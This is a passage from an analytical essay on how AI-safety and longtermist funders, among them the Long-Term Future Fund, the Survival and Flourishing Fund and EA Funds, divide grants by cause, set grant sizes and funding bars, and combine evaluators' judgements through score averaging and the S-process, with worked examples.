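Training grants can pay for a teacher, a course or free time. In the late 2021 round, a doctoral student at Columbia University received $20,000 to hand off other tasks and read about AI safety. Bergal and colleagues explain that the fund declined to buy him out of his teaching as well, because teaching was probably useful to him at that stage. Another grant, of $45,000, paid for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Oliver Habryka, who assessed that grant, had little information about the apprentice and was mainly betting on Wentworth.

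The largest grant on the list, $305,000, paid for the first summer fellowship of PIBBSS, a programme that pairs people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Hubinger supported the grant because of the mentors' quality, although he worried that the fellows might not stay in the field.

Community-building grants support both the AI safety field and effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $22,570 for speakers and events connected with a master's course on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. It also paid $4,562 towards a Nordic conference for current and aspiring researchers on extinction risks. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

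The EA Infrastructure Fund covers most work on effective altruism as a movement. EA Funds says this includes research into which causes deserve priority, organisations that help people donate, community groups and efforts to explain the movement's ideas to new audiences. The fund is meant to support work that CEA would not do itself. In spring 2026, EA Funds was looking for someone to lead the fund, decide its future priorities and run CEA's Community Building Grants, which pay for professional local and national groups from a separate budget.

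Some projects fit two funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) shared the cost of one researcher's work with the EA Meta Fund (later renamed the Infrastructure Fund) because he studied both longtermism and effective altruism.

Grants for forecasting vary widely in size. In 2021 a recent physics graduate received $4,800 for three months' work on how quickly AI might advance once it nears human ability. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Its largest recommendation of that round was $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development.

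Grants for public communication pay people to explain AI risk or to find out what the public thinks of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was due to receive $783,000 from the same round. In 2026, Founders Pledge gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 for large opinion polls and a newsroom. Founders Pledge reports that the newsroom has already placed stories in several British newspapers and on BBC Radio.

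Biosecurity grants in the 2025 round included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $754,000 for SecureBio, the charity that receives SecureDNA's grant on its behalf. Grants for other risks are more varied. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $27,000 to Nick Wilson, a public health professor in New Zealand, to study islands that might survive a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. He found that some could probably grow enough food in a nuclear winter, but that the loss of trade might still cause their technological society to collapse. The fund also gave $50,000 to a campaign for approval voting, which lets voters support several candidates, in the hope that better elections would lead to better decisions in the long run.

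### How the money divides

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that its four funds made between 2017 and 2025. Users can filter them by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by cause, so any breakdown of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by cause depends on the judgment of whoever sorts them. The table's figures for that fund come from a hand count of 28 grants in the late 2021 list, which account for about three-quarters of that round's money. The shares for the Emerging Challenges Fund also come from a hand count.

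*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, by an EA Forum user, breaks down the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants by cause. The user assigned each organisation one or two causes based on its website. The low estimate for each cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it, and the high estimate counts the full amount for every organisation that did some work on it. The shares below use the midpoint.

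| Fund and period | Amount sorted | Share of dollars | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, August to December 2021 | $1.54M | AI 67%, biosecurity 23%, other 10% | AI 50%, biosecurity 21%, other 29% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.2M | AI 86%, biosecurity 7%, other 7% | Biosecurity 2–5%; no count for AI |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2024 | $1.29M | AI alone 57%, nuclear deterrence 16%, mixed 27% | AI alone 1 of 5 entries, nuclear deterrence 1, mixed 3 |

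AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants could be anywhere from 82% to 89%, a large majority either way. The biosecurity share depends on very few decisions. The author's low estimate equals the combined amounts for SecureDNA and SecureBio, and adding the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a small laboratory gives the high estimate. If Tallinn's evaluators had rejected SecureDNA, biosecurity would have received about 3% of the money. No results for 2026 were public by early October, although the fund had planned to announce its main round in September.

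The 2021 percentages are just as sensitive to single grants. The biology degree alone accounts for about 70% of the biosecurity money. The breakdown also depends on how the grants are sorted. When the same 28 grants are sorted by activity, training received 44% of the dollars and technical research 33%, because the degree and the PIBBSS fellowship both count as training. One round from five years ago is weak evidence about what the fund did later, when it handled far more applications.

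Longview Philanthropy's figures for 2025 are less complete, because the summary of its annual report describes the six grants as supporting policy and research but gives no amounts. Policy recipients worked on AI rules in the United States and Europe, government recruitment, and talks between the United States and China. Research recipients studied what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone misuse biology, and how fast progress might affect society. All these subjects involve AI, whereas the 2024 list included a separate $210,000 grant for non-nuclear deterrence.

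### Typical grant sizes

Half of the 28 grants from late 2021 were below $20,000, but three grants of $250,000 or more raised the average to $55,000. The average later fell to about $37,000 across the 327 grants, worth $12.16 million in total, that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported for the period up to April 2023.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says that the successor fund's grants will usually be between $10,000 and $150,000 and will rarely exceed $300,000. A quarter of the 28 grants from 2021 were under $10,000, including those for the Nordic conference and the physics graduate's project. The new fund does not rule out grants that small, but they fall below its usual range.

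The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations are much larger, with a median of about $240,000 in 2025. But 30 of the 88 on its list were for $150,000 or less, and those 30 made up about 7% of the money.

### From the long-term future to AI

An older description of the Long-Term Future Fund listed AI and pandemics as the main dangers the fund addressed. Its scope also included promoting longtermist ideas and improving the prospects of future generations in other ways, which was broad enough to cover island refuges and voting reform. The fund's successor takes biosecurity and nuclear projects only when they involve AI, such as a test of whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. By the hand count above, about a third of the old fund's dollars in late 2021, and half of its grants, went to non-AI work that its successor would mostly reject.

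The new fund will also consider work on some AI questions that have little to do with catastrophe, including whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and how to make a future with advanced AI good, not just survivable. It expects this work to make up a small minority of its grants.

EA Funds says it leaves out most biosecurity and nuclear work because it sees fewer opportunities there and its staff have limited expertise. The second reason is convincing for a team with one experienced grantmaker, whose background is in AI. The first is harder to accept for biosecurity. In a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, Coefficient Giving said it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026 and wanted to hear from new teams. A small fund may add less where a much larger funder is already active, but that would also count against funding AI safety,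 where Coefficient Giving expects to spend ten times as much.

Nuclear projects have other funders. Founders Pledge reports that its catastrophic risk programme received $10.8 million in 2025 and supported unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability. The narrower scope probably most affects individuals seeking small grants outside AI. In 2021 one biosecurity researcher received $16,456 to visit a laboratory in Boston. Today the Survival and Flourishing Fund would require such a person to find a sponsor first, and Founders Pledge's five most recent AI grants were all for $63,000 or more.

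The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also concentrated on AI, but partly because its recipients changed focus. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* suggests that nuclear risk and general resilience to disasters featured more in its earlier rounds, though the author had not analysed those years in the same depth. Many former recipients had moved into AI during the previous year or two, so a fund that kept supporting the same organisations would have become an AI fund without changing its policy.

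Its scope also follows the priorities of one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Shapira (2026), an evaluator in the 2026 round, describes them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Tallinn puts the risk of extinction from AI first. He wants to fund restrictions, such as limits on training large models, and work that might help people survive if advanced AI arrives anyway.

In 2026, however, the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly reversed this narrowing with rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million and evaluators who know the subject. The organisers hope to reach groups that earlier rounds seldom supported. They still connect each theme with AI, arguing for instance that how people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat other beings later, but applicants do not have to work on that connection.

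### The case for small, early grants

EA Funds bases its case for the Transformative AI Fund on an expected increase in donations. It cites an essay on American philanthropy in which Nan Ransohoff forecasts that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well. EA Funds argues that, at that scale, the field will not have enough organisations able to hire people and run projects, so someone has to start more of them now.

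EA Funds thinks more people would try to found projects if they did not have to choose between a safe job and months of uncertain fundraising, though it accepts that good founders are scarce and that money cannot create them. Fellowships and courses already train people for the field, but few programmes help them start projects. EA Funds also argues that many large funders do not make the small first grants that new projects need.

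The forecast is the least certain part of this argument. Its upper figure is almost three times its lower one, and it is based on what donors intend to give, and they may give a different amount or at a different time. Even the lower figure is about thirty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, although the new donors will presumably support many other causes.

Better evidence suggests that the field does not lack good projects today. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. Many of the 2025 applications came from organisations whose funding needs had grown beyond what the round could give them.

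The fund's totals are consistent with his account, because every main round since late 2022 has exceeded the top of its estimated range. After the 2025 round recommended $34 million, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed organisations that could use more from other donors. EA Funds believes the Transformative AI Fund could spend several times its starting $1 million.

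There can be too little money now and too few organisations later. Small grants are easy to justify without the forecast, because good applicants are already going unfunded. The forecast matters more for the future of the new organisations. Those that succeed can grow if the money comes, but if it comes late or goes elsewhere, the fund will have helped people leave secure jobs for organisations that compete for the same few large donors.

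Scale is a harder problem for the argument. If the fund spent its first $1 million on 20 projects and every one became an organisation spending $2 million a year, which would be an exceptional record, they would together absorb $40 million a year, or about 0.1% of the lower forecast. This calculation supports EA Funds' claim that many more funders are needed. Large donors can also create organisations through much larger grants. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution equals 3,200 grants of $50,000.

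EA Funds also cites Coefficient Giving as a precedent. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its support for the programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, from a planned $175 million to $1 billion. It said it was spending early because it expected other donors to follow. The comparison supports spending sooner, but it is weak evidence about starting new organisations with small grants, since much of GiveWell's money goes to large programmes that can already use it.

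The claim that larger funders neglect small requests is partly true. Most grants in the Astralis Foundation's current competition will be between $100,000 and $2 million. But a third of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations in 2025 fell within the new fund's usual range, Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals, and projects on Manifund received an average of about $26,000 each in 2025. The clearest remaining gap is for people who need an answer within weeks and have no organisation to receive the money, and the new fund will fill it only if it answers quickly.

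Ransohoff's argument may be weakest on timing. It holds that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field becomes big enough in time, but the histories of two organisations that the Long-Term Future Fund supported near their beginnings in 2021 suggest that growth takes longer. PIBBSS received $305,000 for its first fellowship, and four years later the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.01 million for it, nearly all as a matching pledge. ALTER, a research and policy organisation in Israel, began with $70,000 for its founder's salary and was recommended for $82,000 in 2025.

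## Scoring applications by committee and setting the funding bar

An open application form brings in proposals that are hard to compare. In one month, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund might have to choose between a Spanish translation of some blog posts and a year of research on how AI models fail. By 2023 they scored all applications on one numerical scale, which they explained to donors that August. A lead evaluator, called the principal investigator, looked into an application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above its funding bar.

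### What the scores meant

A score of zero meant, in principle, that the grant would do no more good than burning the money. A negative score meant that the manager expected the project to do harm, even ignoring its cost. But managers differed in how they scored projects that seemed slightly harmful. One usually gave such projects a low positive score, so that a more confident colleague could outvote that manager. Another gave them a negative score and offered to change or delete it if colleagues felt strongly.

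Suppose three managers score a project 4, 2 and 2.5. The average is 2.83, which passes at a bar of 2.5 and fails at 2.9. The fund used both bars in 2023, so this project could have succeeded in June and failed in August. If each manager had voted yes or no instead, it would have failed in both months, because only one of them scored it above 2.5.

Suppose a second project gets 5, 4 and −1. Its average is 2.67, so it would pass at a bar of 2.5 but fail at 2.9, even though two of the three managers strongly favour it. If the sceptic thought the project was worthless rather than harmful and scored it zero, the average would be 3.0 and it would pass at either bar. It would also pass at either bar, with an average of 3.33, if the sceptic expected slight harm but followed the first manager's habit and gave it +1. The decision can therefore depend on how a manager uses the scale as well as what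 they believe about the project.

### What averaging does well and badly

An average reflects how strongly each manager feels, which a show of hands does not, and it reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each manager's score is typically wrong by one point, and their mistakes are unrelated, the average of three scores is typically wrong by about 0.58 (1/√3). That error is still larger than the 0.4 difference between a bar of 2.5 and one of 2.9, so luck would decide many close cases.

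The improvement shrinks when managers share blind spots or influence one another. In one round at the Animal Welfare Fund, all the managers without a conflict of interest scored each application after reading the conclusions of the two colleagues who had investigated it. Reading those conclusions gives every voter more information but also makes it more likely that they all repeat the same mistake.

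Averaging scores fits poorly with hits-based giving. The scale stops at 5, so a manager who thinks a project could do a hundred times as much good as an ordinary grant cannot express that in a score. A project with three scores of 3 also ranks above one with scores of 5, 4 and −1, although a funder looking for rare, large successes might well prefer the project its managers disagree about.

Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, described several kinds of application that divided the team. Some projects had a large possible benefit but also a serious risk of harm. In other cases, one manager believed a piece of research could help save the world, while others thought it useless. Managers also disagreed about how much to trust an applicant's past success when nobody found the new plan convincing. A colleague added that disputes were more common over governance,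 outreach and forecasting, where grants lead to benefits less directly than in technical research.

A single manager's score can also combine conflicting judgements. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner, although he had long disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions. Turner's work had convinced Habryka that he had been at least partly wrong about one of those directions. Habryka thought this made Turner's research more important to support than work whose results he could have predicted.

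The average also treats every low score alike. A manager may give −1 because they dislike a research topic or because they know that the applicant behaved badly in a previous job, and the second reason should clearly count for more. The managers briefly tried weighted voting but gave it up, and the manager who mentioned this in 2023 had forgotten why. They could still raise concerns about an applicant's conduct in discussion, if they had time for one. The S-process instead lets the most enthusiastic evaluator direct money to a project that colleagues would reject.

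Finally, averaging gives managers a reason to exaggerate their scores. In the example of 5, 4 and −1, the manager who gave the 4 could raise it to 5, which would bring the average to 3.0 and put the project over a bar of 2.9. There is no evidence that managers did this, and colleagues who have to keep working together have good reason not to.

### How many managers scored an application

Most applications never got a committee vote, because by 2023 they usually had only one assessor, with the chair as second reader. According to an answer in Zhang's question session, two or three people usually scored each application, which fits if the chair's check counted as a score. More managers took part when an application was close to the bar, or when the grant was large or risky enough for a mistake to be serious.

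This was a sensible way to ration time when applications had quadrupled, but it made an applicant's chances depend heavily on who read the application first. With a bar of 2.9, a strict manager who scored a project 2.5 would reject it, while a generous one who scored it 3 would fund it. The chair could correct this only by reading the application closely enough to disagree with the manager.

Bergal and colleagues, who managed the fund, said in December 2020 that its process worked well for small grants but did not provide enough accountability for large ones. Habryka doubted that the managers could follow a growing organisation closely enough to justify giving it $500,000 a year. A colleague was more optimistic and suggested splitting the fund into two teams, one for small grants and one for large. This would have allowed a more thorough process for large grants without requiring all the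 managers to coordinate with one another.

### How the budget moved the bar

The height of the bar depended mainly on how much money the fund had. Imagine that it receives four applications:

- one that scores 3.6 and costs $50,000
- one that scores 3.1 and costs $100,000
- one that scores 2.7 and costs $30,000
- one that scores 2.3 and costs $70,000

With $150,000, the fund can pay for the first two, so its bar lies between 2.7 and 3.1. If donors give another $30,000, it can also pay for the third, which scored 2.7. This is the marginal grant, which the fund makes only because it received the extra money. A new donor should care about this project most, because the fund would have paid for the other two anyway.

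The bar was 2.0 until FTX collapsed in November 2022, then rose to 2.5 and reached 2.9 by August 2023. Many applications scored in this range, so even small increases on the scale of −5 to +5 could exclude a lot of them. Bergal calculated that a bar of 2.5 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming managers' scores had kept the same meaning.

Zhang recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the managers had also tried, to some degree, to match Open Philanthropy's standard, as part of a shared bar for work on the long-term future. The two standards diverged in 2023, when the fund ran short of money, and Zhang expected them to converge again by about October if fundraising went well.

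The fund also sometimes set different bars for different fields. When money was tightest in 2023, the managers gave nearly all of it to AI alignment, and none of them objected. A biosecurity project could presumably be rejected at that time with a score high enough for an alignment project. Renewals faced a higher bar too. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund would take a chance on a first grant that would probably fail, but did not want to pay again once a project was clearly not working.

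### What different budgets would have bought

Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang worked out what the Long-Term Future Fund would do with different amounts of money over six months. They wanted to show donors, who often assume that their money supports a charity's average work or even its best, what it would pay for. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score. He worked down the list, adding up the costs, and grouped the applications by how large a budget the fund would need to reach them. The two managers picked grants at random from each group, and Zhang altered and blended the details so that nobody could identify the applicants.

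Each row of the table gives fictional examples of grants the fund would add at that budget, after paying for everything in the rows above.

| Six-month budget | Funding bar | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science graduate with a doctorate to study for a year how advanced AI models fail; $4,000 for an expert to spend three weeks with a biosecurity team |
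| $1M | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety; $120,000 for a year's research into how AI models work internally |
| $5M | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish; $2,500 for two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $10,000 for a workshop on project management; $85,000 for a researcher whose earlier training grant had produced little |
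| $10M | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think important; $75,000 towards a master's degree in conflict and security |

The fund was aiming for a budget of $5 million but had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises. The bar of 2.9 fell between the rows for those two amounts, so a donor in August 2023 was mostly paying for projects like those in the third row. With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would have paid for everything in the first two rows and about $200,000 of the projects in the third.

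The top and bottom rows are less realistic. With only $100,000 for six months, many managers would probably have quit, and those who stayed would have spent more effort referring applicants to other funders. Some managers and advisers thought the fund should not pay for any biosecurity work with that budget, including the $4,000 visit. With $10 million, the managers might have looked for better projects themselves or reconsidered saving some of the money. They would not have funded anything they expected to do harm, however much money they had.

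An outsider would struggle to reconstruct this ranking from the descriptions. The physics student who wants to move into AI safety is in the second row, while a junior software engineer who wants to continue alignment research at a well-known institution appears among the $10 million grants. The difference presumably lies in the applicants' ability and how well they suit their projects. Parikh and Zhang said these factors strongly affected real decisions but gave little information about them.

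They also assumed that applications would get no better if the fund had more money. A reader also pointed out that choosing grants at random overrepresents small ones. Suppose a group contains ten grants of $10,000 and one of $100,000. Half the money goes to the large grant, but a random draw picks it only one time in 11. The fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, so a few random picks could mislead donors about where most of their money went.

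Somebody deciding whether to apply will probably find Zhang's description of a typical borderline applicant more useful than the table. This person has recently left a leading university, or is about to, and wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a research project. A fairly prominent mentor is enthusiastic, but the fund's managers are not. The applicant has attended reading groups or conferences and seems above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. A stronger record or signs of unusual talent would help, while evidence of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would count against the applicant.

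### What just missed the bar

Three months later, with fundraising less uncertain, Parikh and Zhang posted a second list on the forum that CEA runs. It describes ten fictional grants, each based on one to three real applications that the fund had narrowly rejected. Together they would have cost $467,000. In one, an academic asked for $25,000 to spend four months studying how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. In another, the applicant asked for $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, because most national security jobs in the US government require at least a green card. The largest request was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research.

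These applications were not obviously bad, and the managers said that grants just above the bar looked similar. That supports their claim that more money would have paid for useful work. It also means that small scoring errors could have changed which applicants near the bar received grants.

A third list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, gives nine more examples, from $6,000 to $175,000. The smallest grant would pay someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable computer programs. The largest would fund three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The list mixes narrow acceptances and narrow rejections without labeling them. One reader reasonably complained about this, since labels would have let donors check whether they agreed with the fund's choices.

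### Precise scores and rough estimates

Managers scored an application carefully only if the decision was close. They mainly wanted to know how likely it was to clear the funding bar, and did not try to measure how much good each dollar would do. Deciding whether a clearly good project deserved a 4 or a 5, or working out exactly how far a hopeless one fell short, would not change the outcome.

This saved time, but it made the scores less reliable as a ranking. Managers had never tried to get the order of projects near the top right, and that order becomes important if the fund suddenly loses most of its money. The table of fictional grants has the same limitation, so it is most reliable for budgets close to the fund's usual spending and least reliable for $100,000.

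Parikh guessed that managers made an explicit numerical estimate for 5 to 20% of grants. The share was low partly because the same manager often handled similar applications. That manager could estimate the value of a whole type of project, such as a website or a stipend for an independent researcher, then use rules of thumb for individual cases.

One manager preferred to compare each project with a grant that was only just worth making. If that benchmark grant cost $25,000 and a new applicant wanted $100,000, the manager would ask whether the new project was better than four benchmark grants. This method accounts for cost without requiring anyone to quantify the reduction in catastrophic risk, but it works only if the manager has a good sense of the benchmark.

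Explicit estimates often rested on assumptions that were hard to defend. In Zhang's question session, a manager tried to calculate what size of donation would match the value of one alignment researcher who only just merited funding. If the researcher costs $100,000 a year and future money is discounted by 10% a year, funding the work indefinitely costs the equivalent of $100,000 divided by 0.10, or $1 million today. A 5% discount rate would double that figure. The manager admitted that the calculation ignored rising wages and the fact that careers end. It could still help someone choose between working in research and earning money to donate, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular graduate should get $25,000.

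Fund managers sometimes put a number on one part of a judgement. Parikh considered a $72,827 request from Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop with Japanese researchers. He suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, so that the grant would in effect fund something less valuable. He also worried about giving Conjecture's leaders more influence. He recommended the grant, but treated it as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been and warned that this figure was not very reliable.

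### Setting stipends and making counter-offers

To decide how much to pay people, the fund's managers usually started from about 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry in the same place. For somebody who could earn $200,000 a year, that was about $140,000, or $70,000 for six months. The manager normally accepted a request close to that figure. If the request was far off, the manager considered the applicant's record and other circumstances, and was more likely to reduce a high request than to increase a low one. The chair and the head of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

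Parikh argued that the fund had to compete with technology companies, since some applicants could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. A grant also lacks a job's security, health insurance and office. But the discount saved money and discouraged people attracted mainly by the pay. Habryka thought that self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more to cover insurance, taxes and administration. If the fund added that to the $140,000 above, it would pay $168,000 to $196,000, which would remove most of the discount.

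Readers asked why the fund did not base its pay on university salaries, since many of its grantees did academic work. One reply was that professors also get prestige and job security, which a small fund cannot offer. Doctoral students were a harder case. Zhang explained that 70% of industry pay would give them far more than other students in their departments, which could look strange and cost the fund a lot. But the normal student rate would leave them much worse off than other grantees, even if their work was more valuable. The managers had not agreed on which principle to apply in such cases.

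After FTX collapsed, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay people less, even if it lost some talented ones. With $1 million, it could support seven researchers at $140,000 or ten at $100,000. The lower rate is better if most good applicants would accept it, unless the strongest ones would leave for industry.

The fund could also offer less than the applicant requested. If someone does the same work for 20% less, the grant achieves 25% more per dollar, which may lift a marginal project over the bar. The managers wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they did this fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made the reduced offer unattractive. A low request did not guarantee funding. One of the fictional applicants who narrowly missed the bar was a software engineer who wanted six months of funding at half his previous salary to move into AI safety.

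### Spending money as it arrived

The fund tried to even out its spending over months, but not over years. If donors gave an unusually large amount in August, the managers might spread it over the autumn. After a windfall too large to spend within months, they planned to invite more applications and lower the bar, and if donations fell they would raise it. In early 2019, before Bergal and colleagues introduced the year-round application form, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after a round had closed, and the managers similarly reopened applications for two weeks. They then chose the grants through independent votes and discussion aimed at consensus.

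The Long-Term Future Fund gave several reasons for this policy. Its managers were not experts on when to spend money to improve the long-term future, and they thought donors could decide that themselves by choosing when to give. The fund could not invest as boldly as a wealthy individual or a large foundation, so money in its bank account would grow more slowly. Donors had also complained that EA Funds took too long to distribute their gifts. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants it could over decades, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund planned for centuries.

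The policy made the bar less stable. In early 2022 the fund funded projects that scored between 2.0 and 2.5, but in August 2023 it rejected projects that scored 2.8. If the scores meant the same thing in both years, some of the money spent in 2022 would have done more good in 2023.

One manager suggested that the value of spending in many fields grows roughly logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same benefit. On that assumption, spending $10 million in each of two years achieves more than spending $18 million and then $2 million. The manager added that this would not much affect the fund's behaviour, because it did not plan to save for future years. Donors could still even out the fund's income by giving less in good years and more in bad ones, but they would need to know when it was short of money, and its managers would usually find out first.

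## Combining several evaluators' judgements: the S-process

The S-process keeps the evaluators' opinions separate. Each evaluator directs a share of the money, so one person's enthusiasm can be enough to get a project funded, whereas a committee that averages its scores can reject a project that one member considers the best of all. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the method with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The "S" stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. An app shows evaluators and funders which grants would follow from their current opinions, and they can revise those opinions until the last meeting.

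### From opinions to grants

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each project, and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more money. A project's first $50,000 might pay its only researcher, while its tenth might pay for a bigger office. The evaluators read one another's notes, vote on what to discuss and adjust their estimates.

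The funder makes the same kind of estimate about the evaluators. Tallinn might put a high value on the first million dollars directed by an evaluator he trusts, and a lower value on the third million, because by then that evaluator will have already funded their best ideas.

An algorithm then distributes the money in small steps ($1,000 each in 2021). At each step, it gives some of one evaluator's money to the project where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good, given what everyone has already contributed. Tallinn can still change the result. In 2023 the evaluators' estimates implied a grant of $223,000 to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reports that Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

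Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $30,000 each. They are considering a safety lab, a training course and a seed vault, none of which can use more than $30,000. The table shows how much value each evaluator assigns to each successive $10,000 a project receives.

| Evaluator and project | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safety lab | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana: training course | 7 | 5 | 3 |
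| Ana: seed vault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: safety lab | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben: training course | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: seed vault | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to the lab, which she values at 10. Ben gives $10,000 to the vault, which he values at 9. On their second turns, Ana funds the lab again, at a value of 8, and Ben funds the vault again, at a value of 7. Ana values the lab's third $10,000 at 6 and the course's first at 7, so she funds the course. Ben's best remaining option is the vault's third $10,000, which he values at 5.

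The vault ends up with $30,000, which is all the money it can use, although Ana thinks it is worthless. The lab gets $20,000 and the course $10,000. If the two evaluators had averaged their values and spent the $60,000 on the highest averages, the lab would have received $30,000, the course $20,000 and the vault $10,000.

Ben likes the lab too, and if he were spending his $30,000 alone, he would give the lab $10,000 and the vault $20,000. He gives the lab nothing here because Ana has already paid for the part he valued most. An evaluator's final list of grants can therefore look odd, because it may leave out several favourites that colleagues have already funded.

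The funder's trust in each evaluator also changes the result. Suppose the funder values successive $10,000 amounts directed by Ana at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and those directed by Ben at 7, 5 and 3. The funder allocates money to the six highest values, so Ana gets $40,000 to direct and Ben gets $20,000. Ana gives her extra $10,000 to the lab, and the vault receives $10,000 less.

### Exaggeration and strategy

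If Ana doubled all her numbers, nothing would change, because the algorithm compares them only with one another. She can give the lab more of her money only by giving less to something else, so exaggerating helps her less than it would in a committee that averages scores.

However, Ana can gain by understating how much she values the lab. Suppose she pretends that each $10,000 for the lab is worth only 4. She funds the course on her first two turns. Ben sees that nobody has funded the lab and gives it $10,000 on his second turn, and Ana then adds another $10,000. Each project ends up with $20,000. The lab gets the same amount as before, but Ana has moved $10,000 from the vault to the course. By her true values, the total rises from 25 to 30.

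Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, accepts that people can game the method to some extent, but in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* he argues that they cannot do so without it being obvious. He also says the fund is unusually good at shutting out those who try. This is a reasonable defence in a group of six or twelve people who read one another's notes and want to be invited back. It is weaker when gaming looks like an honest opinion, as Ana's low score for the lab might.

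### One keen backer and no veto

The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends the S-process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In its 2023 results, the fund warns that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion. This suits hits-based giving, because a project that most evaluators dismiss can still get money if one of them finds it promising.

It also gives a harmful project more chances to find a supporter. If six evaluators each have a 10% chance of mistakenly backing such a project, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide what happens. Discussion should reduce the risk, because an evaluator may drop a project after hearing a colleague's objections.

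If Ana thought the seed vault was dangerous, no number she entered could stop Ben from funding it. Mowshowitz raised this problem after his first round in 2021 and suggested letting evaluators enter negative values that everyone could see. He also proposed first funding the projects that most evaluators would support if they controlled all the money, so that evaluators wouldn't hold back in the hope that someone else would pay.

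At the start of the 2021 round, an evaluator who objected to a grant could keep it off the public list, though the recipient would still get the money. The evaluators unanimously agreed to give up this power. They wanted the list to be complete, and some feared that readers would take their silence as approval. By 2023 the fund would instead mark a grant with an asterisk if an evaluator wished to disown it publicly, but no grant received one that round.

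### Funding orders and shared costs at Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 and adapts the method for several funders. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which describes how they would spend any amount of money if they were the only funder. For example, an evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for project Beta, then fund both until project Gamma becomes equally attractive. Funders can write the same kind of order for projects, evaluators or both.

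When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose funder A has $6 million and will give a project up to $100,000, while funder B has $2 million and will give the same project up to $150,000. A has three times as much money as B, so A pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the remaining $50,000.

Each funder pays $75,000, and the project receives $150,000. If they had acted without knowing about each other, they might have given it $250,000, $100,000 more than even B thought it should have. Sharing the cost leaves A with $25,000 and B with $75,000 for the next projects in their rankings.

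The splitting rule can also change which projects get money. If Ana and Ben used it with $30,000 each, Ben would have to pay half of the lab's first $10,000, because he wants to fund it too. He would then have too little left to pay for all of the vault. The next table compares the ways of dividing the same $60,000.

| Method | Safety lab | Training course | Seed vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, equal budgets | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
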